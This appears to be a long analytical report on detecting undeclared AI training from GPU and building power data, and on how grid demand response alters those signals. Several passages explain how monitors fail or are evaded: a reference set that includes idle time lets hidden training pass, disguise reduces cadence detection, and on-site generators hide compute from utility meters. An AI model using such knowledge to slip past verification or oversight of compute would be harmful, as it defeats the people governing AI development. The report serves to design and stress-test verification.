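Both classifiers learned from examples of training. A monitor can instead learn only what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings from a similar current probe. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of the declared work, which consisted of generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The model scores each five-second window by how unusual it is compared with those recordings, and the monitor raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above a threshold.

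On the test day, the recordings included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor found all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it appears because the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The test also used one small model, with 168 million parameters, while a commercial site may serve many models to users whose demands change constantly.

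An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but the work may not have been training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

In return, the verifier doesn't have to predict what undeclared training would look like, or trust a classifier fitted to someone else's recordings. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings, which came from the same model of chip. One version labeled 2.4% of the prompt-reading windows as training, and the other labeled all of them that way. So the 97% accuracy Gargiulo and Kulp measured may not hold for inference that runs differently from theirs.

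### How a faulty reference makes the check fail

The monitor depends completely on its reference recordings of declared work. The model learns what declared work looks like from some of these recordings. Kimpson used a separate set to choose the threshold, the score that only 5% of the windows in that set exceeded.

If inspectors record a chip generating text but forget to record it sitting idle, the monitor will flag an idle chip as suspicious. When Kimpson tried this, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the declared idle time. This made the monitor useless, but anyone watching would have known that something was wrong.

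A more dangerous mistake is to leave idle time out of the first set of recordings but include it in the second. The model still scores idle windows as highly unusual, but those scores now help set the threshold, which rises until most idle windows fall below it. Hidden training then falls below it too. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training that gets into either set of recordings can cause much the same failure, and a small amount may be enough.

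A verifier therefore can't assume that a monitor is working just because it flags nothing. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a monitor using references from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. Inspectors should also test the monitor on known training work. This would have exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training and the working one flagged all of it. The test would not expose every fault, because a monitor that flags ordinary training can still miss training that more closely resembles the declared work.

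A site that slows its chips when the grid is under strain might also need reference recordings at each speed. Kimpson did not test this, but the results for idle time suggest that inspectors should record every normal operating state.

### Following the cadence in a building's power draw

The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed for this setting looks for the cadence of the whole run, because a meter on a building's supply can't pick out a dip in the power of one chip. The cadence of a real run wanders. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the entire run for anything from seconds to hours. A power cap that slows the chips would probably slow the cadence too. The detector therefore follows the frequency peak as it moves, whereas a simple test would search for a sharp peak at one frequency. It uses a method first developed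 for sonar and later used in searches for gravitational waves.

The researchers tested the detector on simulated power traces, each lasting 300 seconds with 20 readings a second. In half of the traces, one large training run accounted for 90% of the peak computing load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. The detector had to tell the two kinds of trace apart, even though both contained some training.

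The detector first finds which frequencies are present at each point in the trace. It subtracts the average power and cuts the trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For each frame it calculates a power spectrum, which shows how strongly the draw fluctuates at each frequency, and keeps the 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide. Placed side by side, the spectra form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A steady cadence appears as a bright, level line, which bends if the cadence changes.

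The detector then compares each bin with the others in the same frame. If S(k, j) is the strength of bin k in frame j, and M(j) is the median strength of the 23 bins in that frame, the normalized value is

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j).

A bin at the median gets a value of 0, and one 20 times as strong gets about 3. If all the fluctuations in the building's power draw double, these values stay the same. The detector therefore responds to how far one frequency stands out, not to how much power the building uses.

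Next, it looks for a path across the grid that stays on bright bins without jumping around. A path picks one bin, k(j), in each of the N frames. Its score is the sum of the values along it, minus a penalty for every change of frequency, and the final result is the best score divided by the number of frames:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k(j), j) − λ Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| ].

The researchers set λ to 1, so a path loses one point for moving by one bin between frames. Suppose the cadence shows up as a line 20 times as strong as the median and moves up by one bin. The path would gain 3 points and lose 1 if it followed the line, but gain about 0 if it stayed where it was, so it follows the line. Inference also produces bright bins, but they are scattered at random, and a path loses points when it jumps from one to the next.

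There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to check one by one. But the best path to a given bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame. The detector can therefore work through the frames in order, keeping only the best path to each of the 23 bins, and is still guaranteed to find the highest score.

Finally, it compares V with a threshold. The search returns a best path even when there is only noise, so the threshold has to be above the scores that inference usually produces. The researchers set it at about 0.91 so that 1% of the simulated inference traces would cause a false alarm. One example inference trace scored 0.73. They used 200 traces of each kind for most results, so a 1% rate allows only two false alarms, and the threshold depends on a few unusual traces.

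When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the detector found every run whose cadence varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz. At 1.5 Hz, the most the researchers tried, it still found 96%. The better of two tests that assume a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% when the standard deviation was 0.1 Hz and 23% when it was 0.4 Hz. Disguise sometimes works, but in small-scale training its most effective forms needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. If energy use rose by the same proportion at full scale, the example run would use 187–356 GWh instead of 97 GWh.

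### From five minutes to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a monitor that runs all day. With 288 five-minute windows in a day, a site without a large training run would set off about three alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and calculate p, which is roughly the share that scored at least as high. Each window then gets an evidence value of

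e = 1/(2√p).

The rule multiplies these values as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical inference window, with p around 0.5, has a value of about 0.7 and so reduces the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a value of about 35, and two of these in a row would trigger an alarm. The rule could therefore detect an undisguised run with a strong cadence in ten minutes.

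In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms. It would work less well if a site's false alarms tended to cluster. The calculation treats each window as independent evidence, but a machine whose power draw rises and falls steadily would increase the product every five minutes, all day.

### What the meter has to record

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In the simulations, detection was close to 100% at two to 20 readings a second, 33% at one reading a second, and no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

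The averaging period matters as much as the number of readings. If a meter averages over a full second, each reading covers one cycle of a 1 Hz cadence, and the high and low phases cancel out. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages, even with 20 readings a second, compared with 94% with half-second averages.

Two readings a second is the minimum only for a simple meter with no filter. At that rate, a cadence above 1 Hz appears in the data at a false, lower frequency (1.3 Hz looks like 0.7 Hz), but the detector can still follow it. Some meters first filter out frequencies they can't represent correctly, which would remove the faster cadences. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

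These are modest requirements for specialized equipment, and the grid instruments in Dominion's study reported 60 times a second. The swings also have to reach the meter, but a battery or other storage may smooth them out first.

### Other loads with a rhythm

The detector identifies a persistent rhythm in power draw but not its cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model. Three were a power controller's cycle, a repetitive non-AI program, and inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. The other two performed some or all of the calculations of training but never updated a model. To give the verifier a better chance, the researchers replaced the single score with three classifiers that used several features of each trace. Each classifier labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time. Taking more readings per second would not solve the problem,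 because no meter can distinguish two loads with identical power draw.

The researchers measured at least one of these rhythms on a real A100, where the chip's own power management produced a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever its load was changing. This should matter much less in a large cluster, because the controllers on different chips aren't synchronized. Across the example run's 32,000 chips, the combined swing from power management would be only about 180 times that of a single chip, while a synchronized training swing would be 32,000 times that of a single chip.

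Equipment can also produce a rhythm in a whole site's power draw. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility traced it to the backup power units. That oscillation is much too fast for the detector to classify as training, but a slower one of the same kind might be misclassified.

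A verifier who searches for undeclared sites from the grid must also consider industrial loads. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that a May 2026 alert from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause sustained oscillations. At a declared data center, the verifier could list the rhythms from known equipment and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with signals produced by their own instruments. Compiling that list would require access to the site's hardware.

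Some alarms would correctly detect training that the site is allowed to do. A site may have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and these runs also have a cadence. The simulated inference sites included a few small runs, so the threshold accounts for some of this activity. A site where permitted training made up much of the load would be harder to assess.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

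No one has yet tested the detector on power data from a real building. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements and found that it broadly resembled public power traces, but they could not check it more precisely because companies keep data from whole facilities private. Other researchers often lack this data too. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents about the electrical behavior of data centers and other large computing loads, and found that almost all simulation studies of workload-driven power swings use artificial load profiles or ones derived from chip readings.

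The inference side of the simulation has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues had to build that model themselves and have not compared it with measurements. They deliberately made inference fluctuate strongly so that it would be harder to tell from training, which makes the results more convincing. But the false-alarm rate depends on how closely real inference resembles the model. A verifier could set the threshold using a site's own data from periods without training, if it could confirm that no training took place. Mishra and colleagues found that the data center they studied switched between several patterns over the year, so a few days of data might not represent its normal behavior.

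In their measurements, the most common rhythm at that site was 0.2 Hz, which is below the lowest frequency the detector searches, 0.3 Hz. The detector might still pick it up indirectly, because power that switches sharply between high and low also fluctuates more weakly at multiples of its main frequency. If the high and low phases are equally long, the fluctuation at 0.6 Hz is a third as large as the main one. Kimpson and colleagues did not test rhythms this slow. They note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, although this would make it harder to follow a rhythm that changes quickly.

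The main test also leaves out asynchronous training, in which groups of chips carry on without waiting for the others, so the building's power draw may have no common rhythm. In an extra test, the researchers used one rough simulation of such a run. One of the three classifiers recognized it in 47% of traces, another in 59%, and the third in all of them.

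## What flexible load means and how much of it exists

A data center's power draw can also change for reasons unrelated to its computation. When electricity is scarce, some operators reduce how much they take from the grid, and the power industry calls a site that can do this a flexible load. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists several ways to respond, including moving computing work, discharging batteries and using a generator paired with the site. Each one lowers demand on the grid, so the choice matters little to a grid operator, but it matters to a verifier because the chips slow down or stop in some cases and keep working in others.

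### Four ways to use less grid power

An operator can cut work, which means never doing it. It can also delay work until the grid has power to spare, or move it to a data center on a less strained part of the grid. Delaying and moving work are both forms of load shifting. Or the operator can keep the work unchanged and run the chips from on-site batteries or generators.

| Action | Chips at the site | Utility meter at the site | Operations the run completes |
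|---|---|---|---|
| Cut work | Draw less | Falls, then returns to normal | Fewer |
| Delay work | Draw less, then draw more or run for longer | Falls, then rises above normal or stays up for longer | All, but later |
| Relocate work | Draw less | Falls, while another site's meter rises | All, partly elsewhere |
| Supply power on site | Draw the same | Falls, and may rise later to recharge a battery | All, on time |

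In practice, it can be harder to tell a delay from a cut. Suppose the operator of the example run limits its chips to 75% of their usual power for four hours. The site's draw falls from 45 MW to about 34 MW, saving 45 MWh. If the chips slow down in proportion, the run loses an hour's work. That is a delay if the developer lets the run finish an hour late, and a cut if the developer stops on the planned date with slightly less training done. The power record for those four hours is the same either way, and the developer may not have decided yet.

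Delaying computing work doesn't have to cause a peak in power draw afterward. In a trial of software from Emerald AI, a company that manages data center power, a site held its draw 25% below normal for three hours and then returned to its usual level without exceeding it, according to *AI data centres can act as grid shock absorbers, UK trial shows* (2026). A training run managed this way just takes longer.

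A site can switch to generators and keep its chips running as before. If the example site did this for four hours, its utility meter would show the same drop as a complete shutdown and would not record the 180 MWh the site used. At the example's efficiency, the chips would perform about 1.9×10^23 operations with that energy, and a verifier who estimated compute from the utility meter would miss them.

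Cooling fits none of the four categories, because reducing it saves electricity without changing the computation. It also offers little flexibility. Rahkonen (2026) explains in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, written for the data center research firm Uptime Institute, that grids tend to run short of power in very cold or very hot weather. In cold weather, many sites cool with outside air and have little mechanical cooling to turn down. In hot weather, the cooling equipment is already working close to its limit, and reducing it can force the chips to slow or shut down within minutes.

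Published figures are hard to compare because they group these actions differently. Ember's *Data centres for grids*, an October 2026 report from an energy think tank, counts moving work to other hours or locations as one mechanism and switching to on-site generators as another. EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC™ Framework* (2026), from a research institute that works with electric utilities, covers all of these actions and describes what the grid needs as changes in net demand. A site can therefore qualify either by starting a generator or by stopping its chips.

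### How demand response works

Under a demand response arrangement, the utility or grid operator asks the customer to reduce its demand, usually ahead of an expected shortage. The request specifies the size of the reduction, when it starts and how long it lasts. The customer may have a day to prepare or only a few minutes, and its demand returns to normal when the period ends.

Some arrangements give the utility more direct control. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* describes UK trials in December 2025 in which the utility could set the size, timing and speed of each reduction through a cloud interface, and software at the data center then adjusted the computing load. Texas requires any load of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect it remotely in an emergency (Latitude Media, 2026). A site that drew only the example run's 45 MW would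 fall below that threshold.

Requests to cut power use can be rare. In MISO, the grid that covers much of the central United States, nearly 95% of the resources that reduce demand take part only as emergency resources, according to FERC, the federal energy regulator. The rest offer reductions in the electricity market alongside power plants, so they may have to respond more often.

Utilities have traditionally paid customers to be flexible about when they use power. For new data centers, connecting to the grid earlier is often worth more than these payments. EPRI explains that grid operators have to plan as if a large new load will draw its full power even in extreme conditions, such as a winter evening peak. If the grid can't supply that much in those few hours, the data center has to wait for new lines or power plants. A data center that agrees to use less in those hours may be able to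 connect sooner.

The Texas law, however, imposes its requirements without offering a faster connection in return, which the Energy Systems Integration Group says may make such programs less attractive than ordinary service (ESIG, 2026). Some also doubt that voluntary promises will hold. According to Latitude Media, the independent market monitor for PJM, the largest US electricity market, called flexibility a "regulatory fiction" and argued that it can't be guaranteed unless someone has binding authority to curtail the load.

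### Measuring a reduction that nobody can see directly

The utility can measure how much power a site drew during a request. It can't measure how much the site would have drawn without one, so it has to estimate this figure, the baseline. The reduction is then

reduction = baseline − metered draw.

A common method averages the site's draw in the same hours on recent ordinary days, sometimes with an adjustment for its use earlier on the day of the request. If the example site normally draws 45 MW and falls to 36 MW for four hours, the utility credits it with a 9 MW reduction, which totals 36 MWh over that period.

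The method works well for a steady training run, since yesterday's draw is a good guide to today's, but it works badly when the run changes. If the run ended the night before a request and left the site idling at 10 MW, the baseline would still be 45 MW, and the site would get credit for a 35 MW reduction that would have happened anyway. An operator could also inflate its credit by drawing extra power on the days that set the baseline. Some contracts avoid the problem by requiring the site to stay below a fixed level during a request, whatever it was drawing before.

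A credited reduction gives a verifier only weak evidence about computation. The 36 MWh reduction in the example could come from training that the operator postponed or moved to another state, or from a battery that supplied the energy while every chip kept working. A utility interested only in relief for the grid doesn't need to find out which.

### What operators have promised

Google has the largest publicly announced commitment covered here. In March 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) announced that Google had included 1 GW of demand response in long-term contracts with US utilities. The utilities it names are Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. Google says it will provide this demand response by limiting or shifting part of its machine-learning work. Because this changes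 the computation itself, it should affect the chips' power draw as well as the utility's readings.

One gigawatt is about 22 times the example run's draw, but it is a capacity, not an amount of energy. If Google cut its demand by the full gigawatt for 88 hours a year, it would reduce its electricity use in those hours by 88 GWh, slightly less than the example run's total. The actual hours are not public, and Rahkonen notes that Google has not disclosed how long its responses must last, how much each site has committed, or whether participation is voluntary. An outsider therefore can't tell from the announcement which sites' power records will show changes, or how often.

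Google itself says that its flexibility is limited. Terrell writes that only certain locations will have this capability. According to Barnard (2026), in *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job*, Google told MISO in a submission the month before the announcement that flexibility is a finite resource that grid operators should use sparingly, mainly in emergencies and just before them. Barnard considers the two statements consistent, because Google's main business is selling computing services and it can offer only the flexibility that is left over.

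EPRI published its Flex MOSAIC classification the same month to give utilities and data centers standard terms for such promises. It has five classes, and sites in the later ones must also be able to meet the requirements of Classes A and B. Rahkonen describes the classes as follows.

| Class | Notice | Length of each response | Use over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One day | Up to 5 hours | About 1% of hours (88) |
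| B | One day | Up to 5 hours | Up to 5% (438) |
| C | One day | More than 24 hours | Up to 10% (876) |
| D | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | Up to 8% (701) |
| E | 5 minutes | More than 24 hours | More than 30% (over 2,600) |

Some of these details may change. For Class C, a presentation from EPRI (2026) describes events of up to 24 hours, while Rahkonen gives more than 24 hours and says the length is still under discussion. There is also little guidance yet on how deep each reduction must be. More than 50 organizations have signed a letter supporting the framework, but EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries* describes it as non-binding and says EPRI does not set standards.

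The classes still give a sense of scale. According to an EPRI demonstration tool that Rahkonen cites, a site can qualify for Class A if 20% of its computing is flexible, which for the example run would be about 9 MW. Even if all 88 hours fell within the run's 90 days, the site would use only 0.8 GWh less in those hours, or 0.8% of the total. But at five hours each, it would take at least 18 responses to fill those 88 hours, so the interval data could show dips on one day in five.

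### Why the estimates differ

Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity* projects that only about 3% of global data center capacity will be able to take part in load shifting by 2030. Ember expects about 87% of capacity to run cloud services, corporate IT systems and AI inference, which it considers hard to pause or move because users need immediate responses. In seven of the nine markets Ember studied, load shifting could lower peak demand by less than 0.6%. Ember relies on assumptions from earlier literature because data centers publish little about their operations.

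Other studies suggest that flexibility is far more important. *Key Takeaways* (Nicholas Institute, Duke University, 2026) estimates that flexibility could save the US electricity system $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade in most of the scenarios modeled. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, MIT, 2025) found savings in all three US regions it modeled. In a European model by Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, a small amount of flexibility could replace several power plants.

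| Study | What it estimates | Assumption about flexibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Capacity able to shift load by 2030 | Depends on the type of work at each site | About 3% worldwide |
| Nicholas Institute | Value to the US electricity system | At the low end, data centers avoid only 1% of peak hours | 10–50% less new capacity from efficient gas plants |
| Knittel and colleagues | Effect on costs and emissions in three US regions | Up to 20% of load can move by 1 to 24 hours | Costs fall by up to 5% in Texas |
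| Agora Energiewende | Effect of requiring minimum flexibility in Europe | Response in 1.5% of hours, affecting 0.6% of data center demand | 4 GW less fossil or other thermal capacity by 2035 |

Ember estimates how much work can move, while the other three assume an amount and calculate its effects. The results are easier to reconcile given that utilities build power plants to meet demand in the few busiest hours of the year. These plants are expensive even if they seldom run, so avoiding a small amount of demand in those hours can save a lot of money. In Agora Energiewende's model, 4 GW of plants become unnecessary when data centers manage only about 1 TWh of their annual demand flexibly. When operators in the same model can use every kind of flexibility, they adjust about 20% of annual load.

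Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much work can wait. Knittel and colleagues base their 20% ceiling on the observation that data centers typically use about 80% of their capacity, which leaves 20% free to absorb work from other hours. But work can't always be postponed just because there is free capacity later. A site serving a chatbot may have idle chips at night, but its daytime users won't wait until then for an answer. Knittel and colleagues also test much lower levels, from 1% of the shiftable portion upward, so Ember's figure falls within their range. They found that much of the benefit of full flexibility remained when operators could move only 12% of their load by up to 12 hours.

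Free capacity also determines how quickly a site can catch up after a pause. A site that normally uses 80% of its capacity and stops for four hours has to make up 3.2 hours of full-capacity work. With only a fifth of its capacity free, this takes 16 hours, so a four-hour dip in the power record would be followed by most of a day of unusually high draw.

The direction of these shifts depends on the local grid. In the MIT model, summer load in the Mid-Atlantic moves from night to midday, when solar power is cheap, while in Texas it often moves away from midday because air conditioning raises demand then. Knittel and colleagues assume that a data center without flexibility draws constant power all year, so shifting makes the load uneven in both regions.

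### Which AI work can wait

Most training can be delayed more easily than most inference because no user is waiting for an answer. A developer can schedule a training run around a power shortage, pause it at a convenient point or limit the chips' power. According to *AI data centres can act as grid shock absorbers, UK trial shows*, Emerald AI's software sorts jobs into three groups, which the operator can slow by up to 10%, 25% or 50% on average. The 50% limit applies over six hours. Live inference continues at full speed.

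Operators can postpone some inference too. A developer that uses a model to generate training data, for example, may not need the results until the next day. Some batch inference may have a power cycle like that of training, so a power monitor may be most likely to misclassify the inference that operators can most easily postpone.

Ember also concludes that training sites have more scope to shift their demand, although they make up the smallest share of global capacity. This makes the 3% figure less reassuring for a verifier. If the 13% of capacity outside Ember's 87% were all training, and supplied all of the flexible 3%, about a quarter of training capacity could shift. The global figure is compatible with one training site in four being fully flexible, or with every training site being able to shift a quarter of its load. In the second case, all the sites a verifier most wants to monitor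 would have some flexibility, even though few data centers do overall.

There is a good argument that developers will slow or reschedule their largest training runs last. A company's most important run has deadlines, and other projects may depend on the result. In the UK trials, operators cut power by up to 40% while keeping high-priority work at its agreed level of service. A developer with a mixture of jobs could give its largest run the same priority and slow its experiments and small fine-tuning jobs instead. The run's power draw would then remain steady while the rest of the site's load varied.

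This is harder when one run occupies nearly the whole site. If the example run accounted for 90% of the site's computing load, pausing everything else would reduce that load by only 10%. To reach 20%, the operator would have to slow the run itself or use another source of power. Both arguments are inferences, since operators rarely say which jobs they slow. If both are correct, flexibility will probably affect dedicated training sites more than sites where a large run shares space with less urgent work.

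Flexibility also depends on who controls the chips. Google can delay its own machine-learning work because it runs both the building and the software. A colocation company, which provides space and power for customers' computers, needs its tenants' agreement to do this. Rahkonen points out that the service contract would have to cover any reduction in computing and give tenants enough notice to plan. A colocation company may therefore find it easier to promise grid operators the use of a battery or generator, even when a tenant's work could wait.

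### Why operators keep their chips busy

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. At 1.4 kW per chip and an assumed price of $100 per MWh, running one of the example's chips for an hour costs 14 cents in electricity. If an hour of that chip's time is worth $2, also an assumption, pausing it would be worthwhile only if electricity cost more than about $1,400 per MWh.

The savings in the Duke study change this only slightly. Duke's Nicholas Institute estimates that flexibility could lower the average price data centers pay by $2.50 to $8 per MWh. The example run would save between $240,000 and $780,000. It needs about 69 million chip-hours, worth $138 million at $2 each, so the saving would be at most 0.6% of that value. Some of the saving would come from lower market prices, which an operator might benefit from even if only other data centers were flexible.

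Training schedules also discourage shutdowns. REA (2026), a British trade association, quotes operating rates of over 80% for data centers training AI models and about 40% for those doing inference. A training site therefore has work that can wait but relatively little spare capacity for catching up later, while an inference site has more spare capacity but work that can't wait. If a run already uses every chip available, each hour of complete shutdown delays the finished model by at least an hour.

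Connecting to the grid earlier can outweigh all of this. Aligned Data Centers expects to open a site two years ahead of schedule after agreeing to install a 31 MW battery that lets the local utility reduce the site's grid draw remotely, according to Latitude Media. Two more years at 45 MW would provide about 790 GWh, enough for eight of the example runs. Over the same two years, Class A responses of 9 MW would affect at most 1.6 GWh. A developer short of power therefore has a strong reason to accept flexibility in return for an earlier connection, even if it would never pause a run to save money on electricity.

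Accepting it doesn't require the developer to pause any computation, though. Aligned's battery can lower the site's grid draw while the chips continue to work, and many operators are likely to prefer this. EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026) reports that, in Ember's analysis, on-site generation could relieve the grid by nearly five times as much as load shifting. Developers have already announced 40 GW of on-site generation for data centers in Texas. If they use that capacity to respond to the grid, much of the flexibility utilities record will involve no change in computation.

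## What changes when work moves to other hours

An operator without a suitable battery or generator has to slow or stop some of its computing when the grid is short of power. Suppose the operator of the example run agrees to cut its draw by 25% for three hours on 20 days. The site draws about 34 MW instead of 45 MW in those hours, and the 20 cuts move 675 MWh, or 0.7% of the run's electricity use, to other hours. If the chips do 25% less work while they draw 25% less power, the run ends about 15 hours late.

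### Monthly totals

A verifier who had only monthly bills would almost certainly miss these cuts. Even if all 20 fell in the same 30 days, they would lower that month's energy use by only 2%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about which chips the site uses.

The 15-hour delay is based on the assumption that work falls in proportion to power, which is only roughly true. *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation* (Acun, Hankendi and colleagues, 2026) measured the relationship on servers with four P100s, an old Nvidia chip. Cutting power by 73% while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model reduced training speed by 75%. During inference with the same model, a 71% cut reduced speed by 90%.

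Milder power cuts can slow a run less, because chips usually lower their voltage along with their clock. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) found in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that A100s slowed only modestly when capped near their rated 400 W, and more steeply at lower caps. At mid-range caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than fine-tuning or inference did. If a 25% power cut slowed the example run by only 15%, the run would end 9 hours late and use slightly less energy overall.

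If the chips stay switched on, pausing part of the work reduces power by a smaller share than it reduces work. In measurements by Latif and colleagues, an idle server drew almost a quarter of the power it used during training. With that idle draw, the operator would have to pause about a third of the work to cut power by 25%, and the run would end about 20 hours late.

A four-hour pause every day is a much bigger change. To finish on time, the site has to fit each day's work into the other 20 hours, which takes 20% more chips and a draw of 54 MW. If the chips are off during the pause, the site still uses 1,080 MWh a day, so the energy on its monthly bill doesn't change. If they idle, they add about 5% to the run's energy use. Without the extra chips, the run would take 108 days, and the energy on each 30-day bill would fall from 32.4 GWh to 27 GWh.

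Operators might also delay work to save money. *Chase* (2026), a paper on scheduling AI work by electricity price, estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 21.6 GWh, counting only the chips. A €100 change in the price per megawatt-hour would therefore change the cost of that electricity by €2.16 million. European prices varied by more than €400 per megawatt-hour within one week in May 2025.

But leaving a tenth of the run's 30.84 million chip-hours unused during expensive hours would also cost about $6 million, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Operators are more likely to respond to electricity prices by shifting jobs that would be waiting for available chips anyway.

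### Daily load shapes

Hourly data looks more useful, because a developer has good reason to keep a training run going day and night, while inference depends on when people use the model. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes training power as consistently high and inference power as following a daily cycle that peaks during business and social hours.

*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) quantifies this contrast by comparing the load factors of artificial load profiles from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tool. Load factor is the average draw over a day divided by the peak. The table below adds two versions of the example run, assuming that its draw is otherwise constant and that a paused site draws nothing.

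| Daily profile | Load factor |
|---|---|
| Training (artificial profile) | 98.7% |
| Example run with a 25% cut for three hours | 96.9% |
| Mixed work (artificial profile) | 95.4% |
| Inference (artificial profile) | 92.3% |
| Example run with a four-hour pause | 83.3% |

A single three-hour cut in power use moves the training profile about halfway toward the mixed profile, and a four-hour pause makes it much less level than the inference profile. The differences are small even without these changes. For a site that averages 45 MW, the artificial training profile peaks at 45.6 MW and the inference profile at 48.8 MW.

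A verifier might also look at how close a site comes to its maximum power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which training peaked at about 97% of the available power and inference at about 79%. A training site that cut its power by 25% would fall below the usual inference peak for as long as the cut lasted.

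Real fleets can be even harder to classify. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 185 days of records from 155,410 Alibaba chips running a mixture of training, inference and development work. The records contain no power readings, so Li estimated power from how busy the chips were. The fleet drew about 56 MW on average, and the difference between its highest and lowest hours in a day averaged only 6% of that. The draw was steady partly because chips serving a model use a lot of power even when few requests arrive. A steady draw is therefore poor evidence that a site is mostly training.

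A site's total power draw can also stay steady while its training load varies widely. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a site where inference gets priority on the chips and batch training jobs use the remaining capacity. This mix smooths the site's total draw, although sudden short changes remain. On such a site, training would tend to speed up at night as inference demand fell, and the hourly total might barely change.

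Schedules that follow prices or clean electricity weaken the contrast further. Google has for several years moved non-urgent work to hours when the grid is cleaner, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Training scheduled this way would have its own daily cycle, set by sun and wind instead of users. Inference can follow prices too. *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (2026) models an operator that decides every 15 minutes which models to keep loaded and where to send requests, based on demand, power limits and electricity prices.

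### The iteration cadence

A power cap slows the second-by-second cadence, while a pause removes it. Suppose each iteration lasts one second, and the chips spend 0.7 seconds computing and 0.3 seconds exchanging results. A cap slows the computing but may hardly affect the exchange, which depends largely on the network. If the chips compute 20% more slowly, the iteration takes 1.175 seconds, and the cadence falls from 1.0 to 0.85 Hz.

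The run then completes 15% fewer iterations an hour. In principle, a verifier with a fast meter could estimate the lost work from this slowdown, as long as the operator kept the work in each iteration the same.

The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed should follow this change. This is an inference from their published settings, because they have not tested the detector on a site responding to the grid. Its frequency steps are 0.0625 Hz wide, so a fall of 0.15 Hz crosses two or three of them. Each step crossed lowers the total score by one point, and the detector averages the total over 36 frames, so the final score falls by only 0.06 to 0.08.

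The frequency peak might also blur while the cadence is changing. If this lowered two frames by 3 points each, the score would fall by another 0.17. A steady cadence 20 times as strong as the median scores about 3, so it would still score about 2.75, above the threshold of 0.91. A gradual change would reduce the score even less, because if the power fell over 15 minutes, the cadence would move by less than one frequency step in each five-minute window.

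A slower cadence may come from a power cap, but overheating or a congested network can also slow a run, by tens of percent in research that Kimpson and colleagues cite. A cap can also shrink the power swing, because it reduces the chips' draw more while they compute than while they wait. The detector ignores the swing's absolute size, but other activity in the building could more easily mask a smaller swing. The simulations did not include power caps, so the size of this effect is unknown.

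To pause a training run, the operator usually saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state. *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (2026) distinguishes between keeping the chips reserved during a pause and releasing them for other jobs. If the operator releases them, the run has to reload its checkpoint and may have to repeat work.

Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every hour and pauses the example run 20 times without warning. Each pause would lose half an hour of work on average, and repeating the lost work would take an extra 450 MWh in all, about 0.5% of the run's total. A verifier who converted energy to operations would count the repeated work twice.

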